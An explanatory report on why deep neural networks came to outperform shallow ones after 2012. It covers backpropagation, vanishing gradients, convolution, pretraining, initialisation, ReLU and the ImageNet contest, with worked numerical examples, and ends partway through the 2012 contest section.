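# Why deep neural networks outperformed shallow ones after 2012

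## What is a deep network, and how does it learn?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings. To teach it to tell cats from dogs, a programmer supplies labelled examples rather than writing rules, and an automatic procedure gradually changes the settings until the outputs come close to the labels. The brain inspired the name and the earliest models, but current work on language no longer draws on that biology (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024).

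Deep networks existed in the 1980s, but they became the dominant method in image recognition only after 2012, when AlexNet, a network with eight layers, won a large yearly contest in labelling photographs. They later came to dominate language processing and the board game Go. The record-setting networks had many layers, which is why the field is now called deep learning, and their success is usually attributed to their depth. Testing that explanation requires some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

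### Neurons, layers and depth

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds another number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the bias is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.87. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is an activation function that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so here it gives 0.87. The older sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and here it gives 0.70. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which together are called the network's parameters.

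A layer is a set of neurons that all take their input from the previous set. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden because the training data specify the input and the desired output but not the values in between. Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Depth is the number of layers with learned weights, which includes the output layer but not the input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) shows a network with four inputs, one hidden layer of width 5 and three outputs. Its depth is 2, and it has 43 parameters, 25 in the hidden layer (4 × 5 weights and 5 biases) and 18 in the output layer (5 × 3 weights and 3 biases).

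Not everyone counts depth this way. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes a "five-layer network" whose first layer is the input, so its depth is 4 by the count used here. For transformers, the design behind current language models, depth means the number of repeated blocks, each of which contains several sets of weights.

The border between shallow and deep is even less clear. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, asked experts where it lies, got no conclusive answer, and chose to call problems of depth greater than 10 "very deep". In the rest of this report, a shallow network has one hidden layer, or two if the cited source calls such a network shallow. A deep network has several hidden layers, each computing on the output of the one before.

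A deep network needs activation functions between its layers because any stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Multiplying by 2 and then by 3, for example, is the same as multiplying by 6, and the same holds for whole tables of weights. The bend in the ReLU or the curve in the sigmoid prevents this, so adding a second layer can expand what the network can compute.

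### Why one layer of weights is not enough

The standard example of a single neuron's limits is XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot compute it.

A single neuron cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The input (0, 0) must give 0, so b is at most zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) must each give 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive. Their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is then positive, and since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive as well. The neuron therefore outputs 1 for (1, 1), where it should output 0. Geometrically, a single neuron divides the plane of inputs with a straight line, and no line separates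 the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0.

One hidden layer with two ReLU neurons is enough to compute XOR. In the solution that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, both hidden neurons add the two inputs with weights of 1. The first has a bias of 0 and the second a bias of −1. The output neuron computes h₁ − 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the hidden neurons.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂) |
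|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which were in opposite corners, to the same point, (1, 0), so one straight line can now separate the two classes. When people say that a network "learns representations", they mean this kind of rearrangement at a much larger scale.

A person chose these weights, however. Minsky and Papert already knew that a hidden layer would solve the problem, but as Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1985), there was no learning rule for networks with hidden neurons as powerful as the guaranteed rule for networks without them.

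### One step of backpropagation

Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the error, working layer by layer from the output back. Schmidhuber traces the method to the 1960s and 1970s and its first use on neural networks to 1981.

An example network has depth 3, with one neuron per layer, ReLU in the two hidden layers, and no biases or output activation function. Its weights are 2, 0.5 and 3. The input is 1 and the correct output is 2.

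The forward pass gives 1 × 2 = 2, then 2 × 0.5 = 1, then 1 × 3 = 3. The output is 1 too high. With the usual error measure, half the squared difference, the error is 0.5.

The backward pass computes an error signal for each neuron, which is how fast the error grows as that neuron's output grows. At the output neuron, the signal is 3 − 2 = 1. The second neuron connects to the output through a weight of 3, so its signal is 1 × 3 = 3. The first neuron connects to the second through a weight of 0.5, so its signal is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The ReLU contributes a factor of 1 each time because both hidden sums are positive. The gradient of a weight is how fast the error grows as that weight grows, and it equals the signal at the weight's neuron times the number the weight multiplies. Each weight then changes by a small step against its gradient, equal here to 0.01 times the gradient.

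| Layer | Weight before | Number it multiplies | Error signal | Gradient | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.985 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.99 |

The new weights lower the output from 3 to about 2.61 and the error from 0.5 to about 0.19. Training repeats this step many times over many examples.

Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the weights in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as the forward pass. It is efficient because it calculates each layer's signal from the signal of the layer after it. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs per step for a network with a million weights. However, backpropagation also multiplies the signal by the slope of the activation function at each layer. The slope of a sigmoid never exceeds 0.25, so over many sigmoid layers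 the signal can shrink to almost nothing and leave the early layers nearly untrained, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

Backpropagation worked well on small problems from the start. In 1985, Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and the procedure got stuck only twice. One run, using a single hidden neuron and direct connections from the inputs to the output, solved the problem after 558 passes through the four cases. Their student Yves Chauvin found that widening the hidden layer from 2 neurons to 32 cut the number of presentations needed from about 245 to about 120, an early sign that width can make learning easier even when a narrow network is enough.

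The 1986 network of depth 4 learned a harder task. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on facts from two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Colin has aunt", for example, the network had to output the aunt's name. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it then got the other four right. Four test cases are not many, but the network had three hidden layers and learned by backpropagation 26 years before AlexNet.

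### Convolution

In the networks described so far, every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer. For photographs, this requires too many weights. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and a hidden layer of the same size. Fully connecting them takes a million times a million weights, or 10¹².

Two assumptions about images reduce the number of weights. The first is that a useful pattern, such as an edge, looks the same wherever it appears, so every position can share one set of weights, which leaves about 4 million. The second is that a neuron detecting an edge needs only the pixels nearby. If it uses pixels fewer than ten away in each direction, a few hundred weights remain. A convolutional network has layers that apply the same small filters at every position of an image.

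A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across an image. For example, an image might have the pixel values 0, 1, 2 in the top row, 3, 4, 5 in the middle and 6, 7, 8 at the bottom, and a filter might have the weights 0, 1 above 2, 3. At the top left corner, the filter's output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. At the other three positions, it is 25, 37 and 43. These four outputs form a feature map. The filter needs only four weights to produce them, whereas fully connecting nine inputs to four outputs would need 36. A real convolutional layer has many filters, each producing one feature map, and the number of feature maps is the layer's width.

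Convolution reduces the number of weights much more than the amount of computation. A filter of 100 weights applied at a million positions still requires 100 million multiplications. In a convolutional network, depth also makes the outputs of later layers depend on larger parts of the image. In the toy example, each output depends on only four pixels, but the output of a second 2-by-2 filter applied to those four outputs would depend on all nine.

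If a convolutional network's assumptions are wrong for some kind of data, the network may struggle to fit even its training examples. The assumptions are mostly right for photographs, and researchers knew this early. LeNet, the first convolutional network in successful practical use, dates from long before 2012.

### Training error, test error and ablation

Training error is the error on the examples used to set the network's weights, while test error is the error on examples not used in training. Only test error indicates whether the network has learned anything useful. A program that stores every training photograph with its label has a training error of zero but can only guess at a new photograph. Overfitting is a milder and far more common form of this problem, in which a network fits peculiarities of its training examples and its test error rises as a result.

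Zhang and colleagues note that deep networks generalise well on real problems, often better as they grow larger and deeper, even though they have enough capacity to memorise random labels. Standard measures of complexity do not explain why. More parameters give a network more room to overfit, which for decades was considered a good reason to keep networks small.

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much performance falls. It is the most direct way to test what depth contributes, but removing a layer usually removes its weights too, so a drop in accuracy could come from the lost depth or the lost weights. A careful comparison has to hold something fixed, such as the number of weights or the amount of computation, and the choice can change the answer.

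### The claim under test

Researchers were using backpropagation on neural networks by the late 1980s, so the ability to learn cannot by itself explain why the records came after 2012. The proposed explanation is depth. Fleuret says in his lecture *Benefits of depth*, "Using deeper architectures has been key in improving performance". According to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), increasing the depth gives "vastly more efficient networks".

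The claim worth testing is that a deeper network, given the same number of weights or the same computation, trains to a lower test error on the tasks that matter, by enough to account for the records. Training a network with several hidden layers was not new, since the family-tree network had three. Shallow networks are also capable of the task in principle, because a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if it is wide enough, though Zhang and colleagues add that the number of neurons may be absurdly large.

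Other things besides depth also changed between the 1980s and 2012, so there are several rival explanations. One is data, since networks with many parameters overfit small collections and, according to *Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning Applied to the Majority Vote Model* (2025), "require large training datasets". Another is computation. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) credits the rise of deep learning to faster hardware, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple operations in parallel. Better training methods, such as the ReLU or switching off random neurons during training, may have improved networks of any depth. In image recognition, the cause might be convolution, which builds knowledge about pictures into the network before training starts. In Go, the programs also search through possible sequences of moves, so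 some of their strength may not come from the network at all.

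## Why did most neural networks stay shallow until about 2006, and what made deeper ones trainable?

Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers in 1986, but for the next twenty years most neural networks had only one or two. Researchers had little theoretical reason to add layers, and those who did usually found that training stalled. Glorot and Bengio wrote in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010) that deep networks do not seem to have been trained successfully before 2006. This holds for most attempts, although banks were using a deep network to read cheques in the 1990s.

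### One hidden layer is enough in principle

In 1989 several groups independently proved what people now call the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved it for activation functions that rise continuously from 0 to 1, as the sigmoid does. Take any continuous function f of several inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any tolerance ε, however small. Then some number m of hidden neurons, with some choice of weights and biases, gives a network

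F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

whose output is within ε of f(x) for every input x. Here σ is the activation function, and each term is one hidden neuron times its output weight. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, extended the result to a much wider class of functions, provided the network has enough hidden neurons.

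A case with one input shows why this is plausible. Suppose the target is x² for x between 0 and 1, and each hidden neuron is a switch that outputs 1 once x reaches its threshold and 0 before that. Twenty neurons have thresholds at 0, 0.05, 0.10, up to 0.95, and each neuron's output weight is the amount x² has grown since the previous threshold. The network's output is then a staircase that follows the curve. At x = 0.52, eleven switches are on and the output is 0.25, while the true value is 0.2704. Since x² never rises faster than 2 per unit of x, steps of width 0.05 keep the error within 0.1. Keeping it within 0.01 by the same method takes 200 neurons.

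People understandably took the universal approximation theorem as a reason to stop at one hidden layer. If one layer can approximate any continuous function, a second adds nothing in principle, and in practice it made training slower and less reliable.

But the theorem puts no limit on how large the network may need to be. The staircase idea extends to many inputs by cutting the space into small cells, and Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, note that such a construction needs on the order of (1/δ)ᵈ neurons for d inputs and cells of side δ. With cells of side 0.1, that is 100 neurons for two inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a small picture. These counts are for one crude method, and some functions need far fewer neurons. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that for a certain class of smooth functions, the average error of a network with one hidden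 layer of m neurons falls in proportion to 1/√m, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many neurons. Depth separation theorems show that for some other functions, a shallow network needs vastly more neurons than a deep one.

The theorem also does not cover learning or test error. Cybenko assumed that such networks could not approximate some continuous function and derived a contradiction. This proves that good weights exist but gives no way to find them, and backpropagation may never reach them.

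Experiments also gave researchers little reason to go deeper. The usual test was MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) listed the best results from ordinary backpropagation in networks not designed specifically for images. One hidden layer of 800 neurons gave an error of 1.53%, and two hidden layers of 500 and 300 neurons gave 1.51%. The two networks were fairly similar in size, with about 636,000 and 546,000 parameters, and the deeper one misclassified only two fewer of the 10,000 test images. Changing the training procedure made far more difference. An older network with hidden layers of 500 and 150 neurons, trained on squared error, had an error of 2.95%.

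### Why the error signal fades

Researchers who tried more layers ran into the vanishing gradient problem. Hochreiter worked out its cause in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*.

Since the error signal picks up a weight and a slope at every layer, the signal that arrives after a single path through q layers is the signal that set out times

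(slope₁ × weight₁) × (slope₂ × weight₂) × … × (slope_q × weight_q).

A sigmoid neuron with output y has a slope of y(1 − y), which peaks at 0.25 when y is one half. With weights of 1, each layer therefore cuts the error signal to a quarter of its size or less, and at most 1/65,536 remains after eight layers. Hochreiter observed that outputs mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.8 and calculated an average slope of 0.22 over that range, which leaves about 1/182,000 after eight layers.

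Larger weights do not cure vanishing gradients. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* (Hochreiter, 1998) shows that the product of slope and weight stays below 1 whenever the weight is smaller than 4. But a larger weight also pushes the neuron toward the flat end of the sigmoid, where the slope is small. For a neuron with an input of 1 and no bias, a weight of 1 gives an output of 0.73, a slope of 0.197 and a product of 0.197. A weight of 4 gives an output of 0.98 and a slope of 0.018, so the product drops to 0.07. The best weight for this neuron is about 1.54, which gives a product of only 0.22. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it scales every layer's changes equally and the early layers remain as far behind.

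A real layer has many neurons, so the signal reaches an early neuron along many paths. The contributions from these paths add up, but some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Hochreiter proved that if each of n neurons per layer has weights smaller than 4/n, the total still shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. Larger weights can instead make the signal grow exponentially, and then each update moves the early weights far past their target. In his thesis, weights sometimes grew until they caused numerical overflow.

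Hochreiter was mainly interested in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own output back in. A recurrent network that runs for 100 steps is equivalent to a network with 100 layers that share the same weights, so training it to remember something for a long time is nearly the same problem as training a very deep network.

*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) studies this problem in a single neuron that had to remember one bit, positive or negative, through a sequence of random noise. The neuron used the tanh function, which resembles the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. If the weight from the neuron to itself is above 1, the neuron has a positive and a negative stable resting value, and sufficiently weak noise cannot move it between them. On 20-step sequences, training rarely succeeded if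 the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. On much longer sequences, it hardly ever succeeded.

In a recurrent network that holds a memory despite noise, small disturbances die out. The error signal used in training measures how much a small disturbance affects later results, so it shrinks too. For example, a tanh unit that feeds back into itself with a weight of 1.25 settles at about 0.71, where each step multiplies the error signal by 0.62. After 20 steps, about 1/15,000 of the signal is left. Bengio and colleagues proved more generally that a system of this kind can either store information robustly or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both.

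Unlike recurrent networks, ordinary deep networks have separate weights for each layer and don't need to store a bit of information indefinitely despite noise. A designer can therefore try to keep the factor by which each layer scales the error close to 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did something similar for recurrent networks in the 1990s with long short-term memory (LSTM), in which the error passes through special neurons without changing size. On a simple memory task, a standard gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials when the network had to remember an input for 4 steps, but in none when it had to remember it for 10, even after five million training sequences. LSTM learned a harder version with a gap of 1,000 steps. Residual connections, introduced much later, also give the signal a path along which it need not shrink.

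### Support vector machines

While deep networks were failing to train, researchers had a good alternative that did not need layers, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Many problems have no flat boundary between the classes, so the SVM first maps the examples into a space with more coordinates.

For XOR, for example, adding a third coordinate equal to x₁x₂ makes the two classes separable, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ is 1 for the two inputs that should give 1 and 0 for the other two. A hidden layer of neurons learns this kind of rearrangement. In an SVM, a person chooses it beforehand by choosing a kernel, a formula that gives the similarity of two examples in the larger space without computing the new coordinates. For images of 784 pixels, a polynomial kernel of degree 9 corresponds to roughly 3 ×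 10²⁰ coordinates, but the computer only has to multiply two images pixel by pixel, add up the products, add 1, and raise the result to the ninth power.

SVMs were appealing because training one is an optimisation problem with no local minima to get stuck in, so the same data and settings give the same classifier. A neural network's result depended on its random starting weights, its learning rate and a good deal of skill. SVMs were also at least as accurate. In 2002, Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reported an error of 1.4% on MNIST, slightly better than the best plain backpropagation networks, and 0.56% after adding copies of the training images shifted by a pixel or two.

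The kernel was also the SVM's weak point, because an SVM cannot learn a better kernel from the data the way a hidden layer learns features. Hinton and colleagues added that it was hard to see how an SVM could use image-specific tricks, such as sharing weights between positions. The most successful neural networks of the period were based on those tricks.

### LeCun's digit readers

Yann LeCun joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988 and trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. One of his early experiments separates the effect of depth from that of convolution more clearly than many later ones. He trained five networks on 320 small black-and-white images of digits and tested them on another 160. All five classified every training image correctly.

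| Network | Hidden layers | Parameters | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | None | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One, fully connected | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two, each neuron sees a small patch | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two, the first shares its weights across positions | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Net-5 | Two, both share weights across positions | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Going from one hidden layer to two raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is two or three images out of 160. Among the last three networks, which all have two hidden layers, sharing weights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98.4%. LeCun concluded that a network generalises better when it has fewer free parameters. The test is tiny, but it suggests that in 1989 convolution mattered more than the extra layer, and that the extra layer helped mainly because it could be convolutional.

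The network LeCun's group built for the US Postal Service the same year had four layers: two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 30 neurons and an output layer of 10. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 parameters, because many connections shared a weight. The group trained it with backpropagation on 7,291 digits from real envelopes, which took three days on a workstation. A later version with 2,578 parameters had an error rate of about 1% on zip code digits when it could leave 9% of them unclassified.

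LeNet-5, from 1998, is the best known of the series. It has two convolutional layers, each followed by a layer that shrinks the feature maps, and then three more layers, the last of which produces the output. It has 60,000 trainable parameters, 97% of them in the first two of those three layers. Its MNIST error was 0.95%, well below that of the best SVM that did not use shifted images. By one estimate, a system that used a network of this kind was reading 20 million cheques a day in 2001, about a tenth of all cheques in the United States.

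Backpropagation could train four or five layers long before 2006. Convolution probably helped, since each filter has few weights and gets an error signal from every position in the image. LeCun also dealt with part of the vanishing gradient problem by using a hand-scaled tanh that kept signals of ordinary size roughly the same size as they passed through a layer. Glorot and Bengio turned this idea into a general rule about twenty years later.

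### Training one layer at a time

Hinton and colleagues revived interest in deep networks by training each layer separately, without labels, and then joining the layers. This avoided the vanishing gradient because the error signal did not have to pass through many layers.

The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible neurons (at first, the pixels) and one of hidden neurons, with the same weights running in both directions. Each hidden neuron turns on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its inputs. In training, the machine receives an image and its hidden neurons switch on or off in response. The weights then run backward to produce a reconstruction of the image, and the hidden neurons respond to that. Each weight changes in proportion to how often its two neurons are on together for real images minus how often they are on together for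 reconstructions. If a pixel and a hidden neuron are both on for 80% of images but only 50% of reconstructions, the weight between them rises by 0.3 times the learning rate. As training continues, the reconstructions come to resemble the images, which requires the hidden neurons to pick up regularities in them.

Once the first layer is good enough, its weights are frozen, and the outputs of its hidden neurons become the training data for a second machine, and so on. Hinton and colleagues proved that each added layer improves a lower bound on the probability the whole model gives to the data, provided each machine trains with the exact method. That guarantee does not hold for the fast method just described, so the proof gives a reason to try stacking layers more than it explains why stacking works.

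Their network had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons and about 1.7 million weights. The labels entered only at the top layer. Training each layer took a few hours on an ordinary processor of the time, after which the error was 2.49%, worse than a good shallow network's. A slower stage then adjusted all the layers together and cut the error to 1.39%, and more training on all 60,000 images cut it to 1.25%. The whole process took about a week.

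The result attracted attention because it beat the SVM's 1.4% and the plain networks' 1.51%, but the margin over the SVM was 15 images out of 10,000. When the group trained the network for six more weeks, its error varied between 1.12% and 1.31%. LeNet-5 still did better with about a thirtieth of the weights because it used convolution. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of depth, since the pretrained network had about three times as many weights as the two-layer one and was trained differently. A pretrained network with a single hidden layer would be a better control, but the published table doesn't include one.

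Hinton and colleagues argued that their method could handle so many weights because it modeled the images as well as the labels. A digit's label carries only about 3.3 bits of information, so 60,000 labels provide about 200,000 bits to determine 1.7 million weights. An image carries far more, so a network that models the images gets more information from the same examples. This argument explains how pretraining could reduce overfitting, but the vanishing gradient made deep networks hard to train at all, and it was not clear which of the two problems pretraining solved.

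Glorot and Bengio report that a 2009 study led by Dumitru Erhan found that pretraining starts the network in a region of weights from which training reaches a solution that generalises better. But Bengio and others had found in 2007 that adding layers one at a time helps even with ordinary training on labelled examples, without modelling the images. Pretraining also kept its advantage when training examples were practically unlimited, so it must have done more than prevent overfitting on small datasets. Much of the benefit seemed to come from the starting weights, so it might be possible to choose good ones directly.

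### Keeping the signal the same size

Glorot and Bengio studied what goes wrong when plain backpropagation starts from random weights. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each on four image collections and tracked the outputs and error signals in every layer. Their main test used artificial pictures of one or two overlapping shapes. A program could generate unlimited pictures, so overfitting was not an issue.

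Sigmoid networks unexpectedly failed at the last hidden layer. At the start of training, the early layers produce random features that do not help with the answer. The quickest way to lower the error is to ignore these features, so the gradient pushes the outputs of the last hidden layer toward 0. The sigmoid curve is nearly flat there, so almost no gradient reaches the earlier layers. A network with four hidden layers got out of this state after about 100 rounds of training, but one with five never did. The same push does no harm with tanh, because its slope is steepest, at 1, when its output is 0.

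Tanh networks still had trouble with their starting weights, and here a short derivation points to a remedy. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs z, each times a random weight w with an average of 0. If the weights and inputs are independent, the variance of the sum (a measure of its spread) is

Var[sum] = n × Var[w] × Var[z].

Near 0, tanh passes its input through almost unchanged, so each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by n × Var[w]. To keep the signal the same size from layer to layer, this factor has to be 1. The error signal on its way back obeys the same rule, except that n is now the number of neurons in the next layer. Both conditions hold exactly only if the layers have equal width, so Glorot and Bengio took a compromise:

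Var[w] = 2 / (n_in + n_out),

where n_in and n_out are the widths of the layers before and after the weights.

For layers of n neurons, the usual practice was to draw each starting weight uniformly from the range between −1/√n and 1/√n, which has a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer then cuts the variance of the signal to a third, leaving 1/243 after five layers and 1/6,561 after eight. The remedy was only to make the starting weights 1.7 times larger, which for layers of 1,000 neurons widens the range from ±0.032 to ±0.055.

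| Five hidden layers | Shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old start | 82.61% | 2.21% | 57.28% | 70.66% |
| Tanh, old start | 27.15% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.58% |
| Tanh, new start | 15.60% | 1.64% | 52.92% | 68.57% |
| Softsign, old start | 16.27% | 1.64% | 55.78% | 69.14% |
| Softsign, new start | 16.06% | 1.72% | 53.8% | 68.13% |

The figures are test errors. Softsign, a relative of tanh that flattens out more slowly, did about equally well with either set of starting weights. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs and Small ImageNet contains tiny grey ones, each in ten categories. Better starting weights cut the tanh network's error by almost half on the shapes, but by only two or three percentage points on the photographs, where the networks still got more than half of the images wrong. Training five layers was evidently not enough to recognise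 objects in photographs, at least with fully connected layers and fewer than 100,000 examples.

The experiment also complicated the usual account of the vanishing gradient. With the old starting weights, the error signal shrank on its way back through the network, but at the start of training the weight gradients were about equal in all layers. A weight's gradient depends on both the error signal and the weight's input, and the inputs were larger in the early layers, which offset the weaker error signal there. The gradients only came to differ in size between layers as training went on.

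On the shapes, every kind of network did best with five hidden layers except the sigmoid one, which did best with four. This is evidence for depth, but Glorot and Bengio did not compare networks of equal size. Each extra layer of 1,000 neurons adds a million parameters, and a network with five hidden layers had about five times as many parameters as one with a single hidden layer.

### ReLU and the end of pretraining

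The ReLU's slope is exactly 1 when its input is positive, so along any path of active neurons, only the weights change the error signal. With weights of 1, the whole signal survives eight active ReLU layers, while at most 1/65,536 of it survives eight sigmoid layers.

A drawback of the ReLU is that its slope is 0 for negative inputs, which blocks the signal. With random starting weights, about half the neurons are off for any given input, so about half the terms in each sum disappear. To compensate, the starting weights need twice the variance, or n × Var[w] = 2. A neuron that is off for every training example gets no signal and stops learning, but in a wide layer this usually does little harm because the signal can pass through other neurons.

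Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton used ReLUs in restricted Boltzmann machines in 2010, still as part of pretraining. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), Glorot, Bordes and Bengio found that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without pretraining when they had many labelled examples. They also thought it an advantage that many neurons output exactly 0, because a lot of natural data is also sparse.

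This removed most of the reason for pretraining. Pretraining had supplied good starting weights, which a formula could now provide, and had carried training past the flat parts of the sigmoid, which the ReLU does not have on its active side. It had also protected against overfitting, but that matters less as the number of labeled examples grows. It required a separate training stage for each layer and a more complicated program. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had already shown in 2010 that plain backpropagation on graphics processors could beat the pretrained network on MNIST.

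The earlier finding that pretraining helped even with unlimited examples does not really contradict this, because those networks used neither the new starting weights nor the ReLU. Pretraining remained useful where labels were scarce, as in speech recognition, and Glorot and colleagues noted that ReLU networks could still benefit from extra unlabelled data.

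## What happened at the ImageNet contest of 2012?

In the autumn of 2012, three researchers from the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest for labelling photographs and beat every other team by about ten percentage points. They were Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, both graduate students, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network, later called AlexNet, had more layers than LeCun's digit readers, but it also had a thousand times as many weights and learned from a collection of pictures created only in the previous few years.

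### How Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later at Stanford, began planning ImageNet in 2006. She had already built Caltech 101, a collection of about 9,000 images in 101 categories. She took ImageNet's categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and kept about 22,000 countable nouns. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes a mentor who told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms could make use of so many images.

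Labelling was the main difficulty. Li and her student Jia Deng worked out that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they collected and labelled the images. For each category, the group searched several search engines for the name and its synonyms, then added words from the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers then voted on whether each image showed the object. The number of votes varied because some categories are harder to judge than others. At least ten people voted on a first sample of images in each category, and a program used those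 votes to estimate how much agreement the remaining images needed. A Burmese cat might need five votes and an ordinary cat far fewer. When the group later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, it found five wrong labels.

ImageNet, which held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by 2014, drew little attention at first. Li's paper appeared in a poster session at a 2009 conference. To stir up interest, she turned part of the collection into a yearly contest, starting in 2010.

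### The contest and its error measure

The contest used 1,000 categories, none of which contained another. In 2012, the teams received 1,281,167 labelled training images, between 732 and 1,300 per category, and 50,000 more for checking their work. The organisers tested the programs on another 100,000 images whose labels they kept secret. PASCAL VOC, the established contest for recognising objects, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. The 2012 ImageNet categories were also finer, with 120 dog breeds compared with PASCAL's single category for dogs.

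With more than a million images, the organisers could afford only one label per image, which causes a problem when a picture shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has not really made a mistake. The contest therefore allowed five guesses per image and counted an error only if all five were wrong. This is the top-5 error:

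error = (1/N) × (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N),

where N is the number of test images and d for an image is 0 if one of the five guesses matches its label and 1 if none does. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5%. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and giving a smaller penalty for confusing two breeds of dog than for confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 they used only the top-5 error.

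### Fisher vectors, the method to beat

In the best programs before 2012, people designed the features to look for in a picture, and the program learned only how to turn those features into categories. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2009) called this the traditional "shallow" architecture, with a hand-crafted feature extractor followed by a general-purpose trainable classifier. This use of "shallow" differs from its use for a neural network with one hidden layer.

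The University of Oxford's 2012 entry, which the team described on the contest's results page, is a typical example. The program first computed two descriptors for each small patch of the image, at many positions and several scales. One was SIFT, a list of numbers that records the directions in which brightness changes, and the other summarised the patch's colours.

The next step turned thousands of patch descriptors into one list of fixed length, called a Fisher vector. The team had fitted 1,024 bell curves to descriptors from many images, so that each curve represented a common kind of patch. The Fisher vector records how an image's patches differ from each curve in average and spread. Suppose there is only one curve, with its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and an image has three patches, described by the single numbers 6, 7 and 8. These lie 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations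 above the centre, an average of 1. The squares of these distances average about 1.17, which is 0.17 more than the 1 expected under the curve. The image's entry for this curve is then the pair (1, 0.17), up to fixed scaling factors. With 1,024 curves and many numbers per patch, each kind of descriptor gave a list of about 135,000 numbers.

Finally, the team trained a linear support vector machine for each of the 1,000 categories to separate it from all the others. The program's guesses were the five categories with the highest scores.

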